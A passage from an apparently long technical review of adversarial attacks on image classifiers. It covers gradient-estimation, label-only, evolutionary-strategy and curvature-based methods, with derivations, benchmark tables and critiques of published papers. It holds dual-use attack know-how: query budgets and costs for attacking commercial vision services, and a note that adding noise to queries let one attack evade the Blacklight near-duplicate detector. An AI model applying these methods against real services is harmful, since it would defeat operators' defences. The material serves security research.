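| ZOO-Adam | 100% | 0.200 | 96.8% | 0.399 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100% | 0.236 | 97.0% | 0.542 |
| Carlini and Wagner, on a surrogate | 25.3% | 2.971 | 5.3% | 5.744 |

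The surrogate was weak because its training started from only 150 images, so the last row probably understates how well transfer attacks can work. The Newton rule was slower than Adam here and found larger perturbations, which may be partly due to rounding. The slope formula divides by 2h and the curvature formula by h², so with h = 0.0001 a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ in f becomes an error of about 0.0005 in ĝᵢ but about 10 in ĥᵢ.

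ZOO-Adam fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 88.9 per cent of 150 images. Its perturbations were about three times as long as the white-box attack's. Each image took up to 1,500 rounds of 128 coordinates, or 384,000 queries at two per coordinate. That is fewer queries than estimating one full gradient would take, but any commercial service would notice that many.

### Random directions

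A query that changes one coordinate out of 268,203 provides very little information. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) change all the coordinates at once, in random directions. Their estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a derivative-free optimisation method.

Suppose the attacker draws candidates θ = x + σu, where u is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and σ is a small spread. NES looks for the shift of the centre x that raises the average loss of the candidates fastest. That average is

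J(x) = ∫ L(θ) π(θ|x) dθ,

where π is the Gaussian density of the candidates. Only π depends on x, and ∇π = π ∇log π. For a Gaussian, ∇log π = (θ − x)/σ² = u/σ, so

∇J(x) = (1/σ) E[L(x + σu) u].

The attacker replaces the expectation with an average over a sample. The resulting procedure is an evolution strategy. It draws a population of mutated copies, weights each mutation by the loss it achieved, and moves the centre by the weighted sum, without using any derivative of L.

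Sampling in pairs brings out the other reading. For each u, the attacker also queries the opposite point x − σu, and computes

ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

over n pairs. When σ is small, the bracket divided by 2σ is just a finite difference along uᵢ, and is close to uᵢᵀg. Hence ĝ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ(uᵢᵀg). Since the average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix, the average of ĝ is g. The evolution strategy and the gradient estimate are the same computation.

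The pairs also remove noise. Without them, every term contains L(x)u/σ, which averages to zero over many samples but can swamp the estimate from a finite sample. With L(x) = 2 and σ = 0.001, for example, it is 2,000u. This term cancels exactly within a pair, as does the term from the curvature of L. *AdvMind* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-sided version that subtracts L(x) from each sampled loss, which removes the L(x)u/σ term with about half the queries but leaves the curvature term. It also gives a version that uses an estimated Hessian to shape the random directions.

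Ilyas and colleagues ran standard PGD with ĝ in place of the exact gradient, attacking Inception-v3 with randomly chosen target classes at ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞. The attack succeeded on 99.2 per cent of 1,000 images with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2 per cent of the number needed to estimate a single gradient coordinate by coordinate. One commercial image filter at the time charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. The median attack would cost about $22 at that price, and a single full gradient about $1,280.

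Estimating gradients from function values is a much older idea than the attacks. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) dates coordinate-wise differences to the 1950s and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) to the 1980s. In SPSA, the attacker shifts every coordinate by the same small amount c, with random signs Δᵢ = ±1, and estimates entry i of the gradient as [L(x + cΔ) − L(x − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ). Two queries give a rough value for every entry. Because 1/Δᵢ = Δᵢ, this is the paired estimator above with random signs in place of Gaussian numbers.

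In all these methods, the test distance must be large enough that noise can't hide the measured difference, but small enough that the estimate reflects the slope of the true loss rather than a smoothed version of it. Too small a distance is a practical concern when a service rounds its probabilities.

Some variants keep only the signs of the estimate. ZO-signSGD steps by sign(ĝ), so a coordinate whose estimate is ten times too large moves no further than any other. The sign is also what the attacker wants under an ℓ∞ budget. However, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *ZO-AdaMM* that this search is only guaranteed to reach the neighbourhood of a solution. Their method instead divides by a running average of past squared estimates, and averages past directions to reduce the noise further.

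### How accurate is the estimate?

Not very, and the reason it works anyway is worth going through. Suppose the attacker measures the slope along n random directions q₁, …, qₙ of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The natural estimate is the part of g that lies in the space they span:

ĝ = Σᵢ (qᵢᵀg) qᵢ.

The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g is then ‖ĝ‖₂/‖g‖₂. If the d perpendicular axes are randomly rotated, each accounts for 1/d of the squared length of g on average. The n measured axes together account for about n/d of it, so the cosine is close to √(n/d). For n = 100 and d = 268,203, the cosine is 0.019, an angle of 88.9 degrees. To reach a cosine of 0.5, the attacker would have to measure a quarter of the axes, or about 67,000.

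Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, show that an attacker who knows nothing about g in advance can do little better than NES when n is much smaller than d. They prove that the NES estimate then nearly matches the least-squares estimate, which is optimal for such an attacker.

A step of length s at 88.9 degrees to the gradient g raises the loss by about 0.019 s‖g‖₂, whereas a random step chosen without measuring the loss would on average not raise it. Each step consists of a small component along g and a large component in a random direction. If the gradient stays roughly constant, the components along g add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random ones partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 steps with 100 fresh directions each, the total perturbation has a cosine of about 0.19 with g, ten times that of any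 single step. This uses 20,000 queries, made in pairs, which is under 4 per cent of the number needed for one exact gradient.

The steps have to be short because nearly all of each step is perpendicular to the gradient, where the loss may curve downwards, and shortening a step reduces the effect of curvature faster than it reduces the gain from the slope. Even so, Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that ZO-AdaMM, which estimates the gradient, converges more slowly than its first-order counterpart by a factor of roughly √d, which would be about 518 here.

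A perturbation can fool a model even when its cosine with the full sign vector is only about 0.2. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested this with the fast gradient sign method. They set a randomly chosen 20 per cent of the gradient's signs to their true values and the rest by coin toss, then took one step with ε = 0.05. The model misclassified more than 60 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet images. This cosine is only loosely comparable with the 0.19 above, which is for gradients rather than signs. The perturbation keeps about a fifth of the exact sign step's linear effect. That is often enough, because an image has so many coordinates that the exact step has far more effect than the attacker needs.

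### Using what the attacker already knows

Least squares is optimal only for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient, and real attackers have some. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry identify two regularities:

- Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9. An estimate from the last step is therefore nearly as good at the next one.
- Gradients at neighbouring pixels are similar, because neighbouring pixels are. The attacker can give a whole square tile of pixels the same value and estimate one number per tile.

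Their attack uses bandit optimisation, a framework for making repeated choices when the only feedback is the result of the choice made. The attacker carries a running guess of the gradient from step to step and uses new queries to correct it, where NES starts again from nothing each time. They compared the methods on untargeted attacks against Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Method | Failures, ℓ∞ | Mean queries, ℓ∞ | Mean queries where NES succeeds, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ2 |
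|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 34.4% |
| Bandits, time only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 30.4% |
| Bandits, time and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 15.5% |

The plain mean query count obscures the benefit of reusing the gradient estimate from one step to the next, because it includes difficult images on which NES fails. On the images where NES succeeds, the time-only version needs 30 per cent fewer queries than NES.

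ZOO had already used a cruder version of the tile idea. On ImageNet, Chen, Zhang and colleagues search for a noise image of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to full size, which cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. By the calculation above, if a share r of the gradient's length lies in the smaller space of m dimensions, then n directions give a cosine of about r√(n/m), against √(n/d) in the full space. The smaller space therefore gives a higher cosine if r exceeds √(m/d), which is 0.107 here. A gradient that looked like random noise would have almost exactly that share, so the attacker's gain comes entirely from the smoothness of real gradients.

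A small search space may also contain no perturbation that works. For one photograph of a bagel, ZOO found no perturbation at 32 by 32 that made the model misclassify it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues then chose "grand piano" as the target, a label to which the model gave a probability of 0.0006 per cent, and enlarged the search space in stages to 64 by 64 and 128 by 128. They also concentrated queries on the regions where the noise had changed most. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed when they left out the staged enlargement, and it took about 2,200 more rounds when they didn't concentrate the queries.

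### Gradients from labels

An attacker who sees only the predicted class has no loss values from which to estimate a gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues replaced the loss with a score. They queried many copies of the image with random noise added and averaged how highly the model ranked the target class. The attack estimates the gradient of this score. It starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves towards the original. It succeeded on 90 per cent of 100 images, but it needed a median of 2.7 million queries because each value of the score takes a batch of queries. When the attacker could also see the top class's probability, the median was 49,624.

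Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, avoid the substitute score by working at the decision boundary, where a single label is informative. The attacker first adds random noise to x until the model makes an error, and then repeats three steps:

1. **Boundary search.** Bisect the line between x and the current misclassified point to find a point b at the boundary.
2. **Direction estimate.** Query points b + ru for many random directions u and a small radius r. Average the directions, counting u as positive if the model errs at b + ru and negative if it doesn't.
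3. **Step.** Move from b along the average, into the region of errors, halving the step until the model makes the error at the new point. Then return to step 1.

The boundary search moves the point closer to x, and the other two steps find a new starting point from which the next search can get even closer. *HopSkipJumpAttack* has versions for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The second step loses little accuracy by using labels instead of scores. If the boundary is flat near b, each label gives the sign of uᵀv, where v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For Gaussian u, the average of sign(uᵀv)u is √(2/π)v, or about 0.8v, so N labels give an estimate whose cosine with v is about 0.8√(N/d). Exact scores used in pairs take two queries per direction, so the same N queries give a slightly lower cosine of √(N/2d), or about 0.71√(N/d).

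However, b has to be extremely close to the boundary, because a random direction in 268,203 dimensions has only about 1/518 of its length along v. If b is much further from the boundary than r/518, nearly all the labels are the same and the average is useless. The attacker therefore has to bisect finely and repeat this after each step, whereas an attacker with scores can measure the slope anywhere.

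*HopSkipJumpAttack* reports that its attack needs significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, a random walk along the decision boundary. In describing HopSkipJump, *Back in Black* (2021) adds that it did better than the Boundary Attack on several defended MNIST models when all the attacks had the same number of queries.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) reaches a similar estimate differently. Let D(v) be the distance from x to the boundary in direction v. The smallest perturbation lies in the direction where D is smallest. An earlier attack, Opt, found D by bisection and estimated its gradient from differences in D, which takes a full bisection for every test direction. *Sign-OPT* replaces each of these bisections with one query. The attacker tilts v slightly towards a random direction u and tests the point at the old distance D(v) along the tilted line. If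 the model misclassifies that point, the boundary on that line is closer, so D falls as v tilts towards u. If not, D rises. The attacker adds up the random directions, typically 200 of them, with a plus sign where D rises and a minus sign where it falls, then moves v the opposite way to make D smaller. Earlier attacks typically needed more than 20,000 queries per image, and *Sign-OPT* reports needing five to ten times fewer than the best of its time, usually with a smaller final perturbation.

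### A better starting direction

Two hundred queries for one estimate is too many if a service blocks an account after a hundred. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present DPAttack, an attack designed for query limits in that range. It builds on RayS and ADBA, which search only for the best list of signs and don't estimate slopes. RayS starts with a plus sign for every coordinate, flips the signs in progressively smaller blocks, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. ADBA compares two flips at a time, which avoids most of the bisections. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that this kind of flipping implicitly estimates the gradient, and prove that its result approaches the sign of the true gradient if the search picks nearly the best block each time.

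DPAttack changes the starting signs and how the search groups them into blocks. The attacker divides the image into small squares and breaks each into spatial frequencies, as JPEG compression does. The attacker then draws random noise that is strongest at the frequencies that vary most across the image, converts it back to pixels and uses the resulting signs as the start. None of this requires querying the model. The method relies on the observation that, on standard models, the frequencies that vary most in a clean image tend to be those to which the model is most sensitive. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the boundary lay at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 in the starting direction, against 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.354 for ADBA's start. The search then flips runs of equal signs together to avoid breaking up the starting pattern.

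The success rates below are for 200 images on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, using the version of DPAttack that chooses the size of the squares for each image:

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gain is large at 50 queries and has nearly disappeared by 1,000. HopSkipJump improved by only half a point between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. An attack that keeps refining its perturbation should improve more than that, so HopSkipJump's settings may not have suited this test. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, at the same ε, DPAttack succeeded on every test image with an average of 19 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53 per cent with an average of 28.

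Neither change helps much alone. With 500 queries against a vision transformer, ADBA's original start and search succeeded on 75.5 per cent of images. Replacing only the start raised this to 77 per cent, replacing only the search left it unchanged, and replacing both raised it to 85.5 per cent. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the new start with the old search succeeded on 37 per cent of images, compared with 45 per cent for ADBA and 50.5 per cent for the full attack.

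DPAttack generally has only a small advantage over ADBA on adversarially trained models. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5 per cent of ImageNet images and ADBA on 45 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 21 and 20 per cent. With 200 images, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Query counts also leave out the risk of detection. Estimating a gradient means sending many nearly identical images, and a defender who logs queries can look for them. Pang and colleagues inferred which class the attacker was aiming for with over 75 per cent accuracy after fewer than three batches of queries. In a test by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, Blacklight, a defence that flags near-duplicate queries, caught HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA in every run and DPAttack in 76.5 per cent of runs. When they added random noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight caught none of the runs, and the attack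 still fooled the model on 43 per cent of images within 100 queries.

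## The case for using curvature

A gradient, exact or estimated, gives the slope of the loss at one point. Researchers who favour second-order attacks argue that the slope changes noticeably within the perturbation budget, so the perturbation that most increases the loss usually doesn't lie along the gradient. An attacker who also knows the curvature, or how the slope changes, can choose a better direction and may need fewer steps. The first attack on deep networks already approximated curvature.

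### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a network output a chosen class t. They replaced this minimum-norm problem with an easier one:

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,

where L(x + δ, t) is the loss computed as if t were the right class. The attacker solves this for several values of the weight c. Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the smallest c that produces class t. But c multiplies the size of δ here, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still works.

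Their solver was L-BFGS, the limited-memory version of a quasi-Newton method named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method* (Rowan, 2025) explains that quasi-Newton methods build a running approximation of the Hessian from the losses and gradients seen so far, without computing second derivatives.

Suppose the search has just moved by s, and the gradient has changed by y. For a quadratic objective with Hessian H, y = Hs, so each move shows how H acts in one direction. If a move of 0.1 along the first coordinate raises the first entry of the gradient by 0.4, the curvature along that coordinate is 4. BFGS keeps an approximation B of the Hessian, and after each move changes B as little as possible to make Bs = y. The next move is along −B⁻¹ times the gradient, which makes steps longer in directions where the objective curves less. L-BFGS saves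 memory by keeping only the last few pairs of s and y and computing the product with B⁻¹ from them. For a CIFAR-10 image, ten pairs contain 61,440 numbers, compared with 9.4 million for the full matrix.

Szegedy and colleagues found a perturbation for every image they tried. They made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label 64 images "ostrich" with a root-mean-square change of 0.0065 per pixel, less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. On MNIST, an average change of 0.058 was enough to make a small network misclassify all its training images. Gaussian noise about five times as large made the same network misclassify only 5 per cent of images. The comparison with noise shows that a deliberate search helps, but not that curvature does, because they didn't run a purely first-order attack for comparison.

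One-step gradient attacks displaced L-BFGS because they required much less computation. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to train networks on perturbed images, which requires a new perturbation each time an image is used. L-BFGS was too slow for this, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient. Training with it reduced a network's error rate on sign-method perturbations from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Their linear explanation of adversarial perturbations also gave researchers a reason to expect little from curvature. Later minimum-norm attacks didn't use L-BFGS either. DeepFool was much faster than L-BFGS, and Carlini and Wagner minimised their weighted sum with Adam.

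### Minimising is not maximising

Newton's method is the standard way to use a Hessian. The searcher fits a quadratic to the objective and jumps to the point where the quadratic's slope, g + Hδ, is zero:

δ = −H⁻¹g.

This point is the bottom of the quadratic if H curves upwards in every direction, the top if H curves downwards in every direction, and a saddle point if the curvature is mixed. Newton's method can converge to any of the three. When Rowan ran it on a small fitting problem with two minima, two maxima and four saddle points, different starting points led to all three kinds.

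An attacker who minimises an upward-curving objective, as in the L-BFGS attack, can use Newton's method directly. For an attacker who maximises an upward-curving loss, the Newton step points toward lower loss. Reversing the step gives a direction that raises the loss, but usually a poor one.

An invented example with two inputs makes this concrete. Let g = (1, 1), let H have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the ℓ2 budget be 0.5. The quadratic model of the rise in loss is gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ = δ₁ + δ₂ + 2δ₁² + ½δ₂². Each row below spends the whole budget in a different direction:

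| Direction | δ | Gradient term | Hessian term | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, g | (0.354, 0.354) | 0.707 | 0.313 | 1.02 |
| Reversed Newton step, H⁻¹g | (0.121, 0.485) | 0.606 | 0.147 | 0.75 |
| Greatest curvature | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Best possible, (λI − H)⁻¹g with λ ≈ 6.17 | (0.461, 0.193) | 0.654 | 0.444 | 1.10 |

The reversed Newton step does worse than the plain gradient. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each entry of g by the curvature along that coordinate, so most of the budget goes to the second coordinate, where the loss curves least. This suits a minimiser, because a slope that curves gently takes longer to reach the bottom. A maximiser should favour the first coordinate, where the slope steepens fastest.

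The last row is the solution of a trust-region problem, which is to find the best point of a quadratic model within a given distance. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the number that gives δ a length of 0.5. Each entry of g is divided by λ minus the curvature in that coordinate, so coordinates with higher curvature get more of the budget. When the budget is small, λ is large and δ points almost along g. As the budget grows, λ falls towards the largest curvature in H, and δ turns towards the direction with that curvature. The trust-region solution beats the gradient by about 0.1 per cent at a budget of 0.05 and by about 8 per cent at 0.5.

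However, a first-order attacker can close most of this gap with one more gradient. At the end of the gradient step, the slope of the model is g + Hδ, or (2.41, 1.35). Using the full budget of 0.5 in that direction raises the loss by 1.09, and the largest possible increase is 1.10. Recomputed gradients already contain curvature information, so a second-order attack is worthwhile only if using H gains more than using the same computation for extra gradients.

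The upward-curving case matters in practice because many image classifiers use the ReLU activation, max(0, a), and otherwise linear layers. Their scores are therefore exactly linear within each small region of the input space. The margin loss has no curvature inside a region as long as the best wrong class stays the same. Cross-entropy does curve there, because of the softmax, but never downwards. An untargeted attacker who maximises cross-entropy on such a network faces the same situation as in the example, while Newton's method suits a targeted attacker who minimises it.

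### Using the Hessian without storing it

Attackers can use H without computing its entries, because most methods need only its product with a vector v. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes along v, so a finite difference approximates it:

Hv ≈ [∇L(x + ηv) − ∇L(x)] / η,

where η is a small number. If the attacker already has the gradient at x, each product costs one more gradient, or one forward and one backward pass. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product for a small multiple of that cost.

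With these products, the attacker can compute a Newton step by conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving Hδ = −g when H curves upwards in every direction:

1. Start from δ = 0 and take −g as the first search direction.
2. Compute the product of H with the search direction.
3. Move along the search direction to the lowest point of the quadratic.
4. Take the remaining downhill slope as the next direction, after adding a multiple of the previous direction to make the two conjugate, meaning that dᵢᵀHdⱼ = 0 for directions dᵢ and dⱼ.
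5. Repeat from step 2 until the remaining slope is small.

Because the directions are conjugate, moving along one does not undo the progress along another. In exact arithmetic, the method finishes in at most as many rounds as H has distinct curvatures, which is two in the example. If dᵀHd is zero or negative for some direction d, the quadratic has no minimum along d and the solver has to stop or adjust H. An attacker who is maximising can use the same method on (λI − H)δ = g, provided λ is larger than every curvature in H.

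*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a different solver, GMRES (generalised minimum residual), which doesn't require upward curvature. GMRES searches the combinations of g, Hg, H²g and so on, called a Krylov subspace, for the δ that minimises the length of g − Hδ. The attacker adds a fraction of this δ to the image, projects back into the budget if necessary, and repeats.

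Qian and colleagues make a sign error in their derivation. Setting the slope of the quadratic to zero gives −H⁻¹g, but they write H⁻¹g. Where the loss curves upwards, their formula gives the reversed Newton step, the weakest direction in the example. Near a peak, where the loss curves downwards, their formula leads away from the top, while Newton's would lead to it. The attack may still work, partly because the solver starts from δ = g and an approximate solution can stay close to the gradient, but the derivation doesn't explain why it should work better than following the gradient.

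They also argue theoretically that the attack should do well on defended models. They bound the gap between their perturbation and the best possible one by 2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ plus a third-order term, in suitable norms, and note that adversarial training tends to shrink this gap by making the loss more regular. But the bound on the first two terms relies only on both perturbations lying within the budget, so it would hold equally for a random perturbation within it.

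The number of steps understates how much computation the attack needs. Qian and colleagues report that the attack competes with 7- or 20-step PGD in fewer than four steps. But at the solver precision they recommend, each step takes 65 to 117 Hessian products on CIFAR-10 and 746 to 1,324 on ImageNet photographs. Four steps with 65 products each require more than 260 gradients.

The finite difference also needs a carefully chosen step size η. In the MNIST tests, the attack worked best with η at or below 10⁻⁵, and at 10⁻² most of the perturbed images no longer fooled the model. But for a CIFAR-10 image and a vector v of length 1, η = 10⁻⁵ moves a typical coordinate by only 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. That is about three times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 0.5, so rounding could distort the result badly, a problem that exact products avoid.

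Li and colleagues proposed an earlier attack in 2018. Qian and colleagues, who call it ASOD, say it uses an approximate second derivative of the loss and was effective against adversarially trained models, though theory and results didn't fully agree. In their tests on two MNIST networks trained on PGD perturbations, ASOD reduced accuracy to 20 and 22 per cent, and the GMRES attack reduced it to 31 and 30 per cent. On the equivalent CIFAR-10 networks, the GMRES attack reduced accuracy by two to three points more than ASOD did. The MNIST networks are poor test cases because they classified only about 85 per cent of ordinary digits correctly, while a linear classifier in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments got 92.6 per cent right.

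### The direction of greatest curvature

Some attacks drop the gradient term and look only for the direction in which the model's output curves most. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, measure how far a perturbation moves the whole list of output probabilities. A standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the first useful term is the quadratic one:

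divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = Σₖ p(k) ∇log p(k) ∇log p(k)ᵀ.

G is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. When the ℓ2 length of the perturbation δ is limited, δᵀGδ is largest when δ lies along the top eigenvector of G. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching, and the top eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue. The attacker scales this eigenvector to the allowed length and adds it to the image. Zhao and colleagues call this the one-step spectral attack.

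Power iteration is a simple way to find the top eigenvector. The attacker starts with a random vector, multiplies it by G, rescales it and repeats. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, each multiplication quadruples the component along the top eigenvector relative to the other. The definition of G uses one gradient per class, so ten gradients are enough to compute any number of products for a CIFAR-10 model, while an ImageNet model would need a thousand.

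Within each linear region of a ReLU network, G equals the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, so the spectral attack follows the direction in which that loss has the greatest curvature. Because δᵀGδ has the same value for δ and −δ, the attacker has to test both signs or take the one that agrees with the gradient. In the two-input example, a step of +0.5 along the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by 1.00, while a step of −0.5 leaves it unchanged. The attack also ignores which class is correct, so the perturbation that changes the probabilities most may not be the one most likely to cause an error.

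Zhao and colleagues treat large eigenvalues as a sign of vulnerability and use the eigenvalues to detect perturbed inputs. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (2019) bases a defence on the same idea.

### Trust-region attacks

A quadratic model is accurate only near the point where the attacker built it. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, let the attacker find out how far to trust it. Their attack looks for a small perturbation in a series of steps:

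1. Choose a wrong class k, normally the one whose decision boundary looks nearest by DeepFool's estimate.
2. Build a quadratic model of the gap z(y) − z(k) around the current point, and find the step within the trust radius that lowers the model most.
3. Take the step, clip the image to valid pixel values, and divide the actual change in the gap by the change the model predicted.
4. If this ratio is above about 0.9, enlarge the radius by a fixed factor. If it is below about 0.5, shrink the radius by the same factor.
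5. Repeat from step 2 until the classification changes.

For step 2, Yao and colleagues use the Lanczos algorithm, which also works in a Krylov subspace and needs only products with H. It can handle mixed curvature, unlike ordinary conjugate gradients.

The best-known results of this attack come from a first-order version that leaves out the Hessian, H, because the score gap of a ReLU network has no curvature within a linear region. Yao and colleagues report that it found perturbations about as small as Carlini and Wagner's, up to 37.5 times faster on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. On ResNet-50 it took 1.02 seconds per image, compared with 27.04 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A fixed radius, tuned by hand, did about as well as the adaptive one. To test the Hessian, they switched to networks with Swish, a smooth activation function. The second-order version did slightly better than the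 first-order one at most step counts, but each step took much more computation.

A ReLU network's scores have a zero Hessian inside each linear region, but their slope jumps at the borders between regions, and a perturbation within the budget can cross many borders. Differences between gradients at well-separated points include these jumps, which exact second derivatives at a single point miss. This is an argument for methods such as L-BFGS, which infer curvature from how the gradient changes between steps of the search.

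### Curvature for one gradient per step

The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) is one such method. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) introduced it as a variant of APGD, with the same rule for halving the step size. The difference lies in the direction of each step. Let gₖ be the gradient at step k and sₖ the search direction. The attacker computes

yₖ₋₁ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ,

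βₖ = −gₖᵀyₖ₋₁ / sₖ₋₁ᵀyₖ₋₁,

sₖ = gₖ + βₖsₖ₋₁,

and then moves to xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + ηₖ sign(sₖ)), where ηₖ is the step size and Π is the projection into the budget.

This attack uses conjugate gradients to search the loss surface directly, rather than to solve for a Newton step. It sets βₖ so that sₖᵀyₖ₋₁ is zero. If the loss is quadratic and the last move was along sₖ₋₁, then yₖ₋₁ is proportional to Hsₖ₋₁, so the new direction is conjugate to the old one. The attack therefore benefits somewhat from curvature while computing only one gradient per step, as PGD does.

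The theory applies only loosely, though. The attacker moves along the signs of the search direction and then projects, so yₖ₋₁ measures the change in gradient along a different line from sₖ₋₁. ACG also lets βₖ go negative, which general-purpose conjugate-gradient methods usually prevent, and it skips their search for the best step length along each direction because the extra forward passes would take too long. A follow-up, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), prints βₖ with the opposite sign, which is probably a misprint, since it would destroy the conjugacy.

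### Estimating curvature from queries

An attacker who sees only scores can estimate curvature as well as slope. Going entry by entry is hopeless, because the Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million distinct entries. Random directions help here as they do for gradients. For a random Gaussian vector u and a small spread σ, the quantity

[L(x + σu) + L(x − σu) − 2L(x)] / σ²

is approximately uᵀHu, the curvature along u. ZOO's Newton variant uses the same formula along single coordinates.

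Ye and colleagues' Hessian-aware attack (2018) combines these measurements into a matrix. In the form that Pang and colleagues give, the attacker computes

H̃ = (1/2n) Σ |uᵀHu| uuᵀ

over n random directions, with the measured curvature in place of uᵀHu, and adds a small multiple of the identity matrix so that H̃ has an inverse. The attacker then estimates the gradient from differences as before, but replaces each direction u with H̃^(−1/2)u. On average the result is close to H̃⁻¹g, so the attack follows an estimated Newton direction. The absolute values keep H̃ positive, which guarantees that a minimiser doesn't go uphill on average, but they also discard the information about which way the loss curves.

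H̃ is a distorted estimate of H even with unlimited queries. If H has no negative curvature, the average of H̃ is H with half the sum of its diagonal entries added to each diagonal entry. In the two-input example, this changes the diagonal entries from 4 and 1 to 6.5 and 3.5. An image has thousands of coordinates, so the added term can dominate H, and the resulting direction is then close to the plain gradient.

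Estimating a small block of H avoids this problem. Berglund, Khirirat and Wang (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Randomized Subspace Newton Methods*, choose a few coordinates at random and use finite differences to estimate the gradient and Hessian for those coordinates alone. With three coordinates, this takes ten values of the loss. The attacker replaces negative or extreme curvatures with values in a fixed positive range, computes the best Newton-type step that stays within the ℓ∞ budget, and checks that the objective has fallen. If it hasn't, the attacker adds coordinates one at a time, up to 20. Berglund and colleagues compared this with a version of Ye and colleagues' attack on an MNIST classifier, with a limit of 50,000 queries:

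| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random coordinates (Berglund and colleagues) | 100% | 2,336 | 2,510 |
| Hessian-aware (Ye and colleagues) | 95.3% | 815 | 4,164 |

The means include failures, each counted as 50,000 queries. Without them, the Hessian-aware attack's mean would be about 1,900. It therefore needs fewer queries than the random-coordinate attack when it succeeds, but it fails more often.

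Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, remove the distortion in another way. Their estimator, ZoVH, extends the reasoning behind NES from first to second derivatives. Leaving out the weights it uses for old queries, it is

Ĥ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ [(L(x + σuₖ) − b) / σ²] uₖuₖᵀ,

where K is the number of queries and b is the average of the K losses. If the attacker subtracted L(x) instead of b, the unwanted diagonal term would remain. But curvature also makes the average loss of the samples differ from L(x), by exactly the amount needed to cancel that term for a quadratic loss. Qiu and colleagues prove that, in this form of the estimator, the average is the only constant that removes the bias, and that it also gives the lowest variance of any constant. They then add a multiple of the identity matrix to Ĥ before inverting it, and correct for the bias that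 arises from using the same queries to estimate both the gradient and the Hessian.

ZoVH also reuses queries from earlier steps, weighting each old sample by how likely it would be under the current sampling distribution. Qiu and colleagues report that it produces estimates with much lower error than classical methods do, on both artificial functions and neural networks. In an attack, reuse helps less the further the search moves at each step. A sign step of 1/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 0.22. If the sampling spread σ is 0.001, the step is more than 200 times as large, and the old queries would get almost no weight.

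## The case for evolutionary and random search

Every attack described so far follows a slope that the attacker has computed or estimated. An evolutionary attacker only needs to know which of two candidate perturbations brings the model closer to an error.

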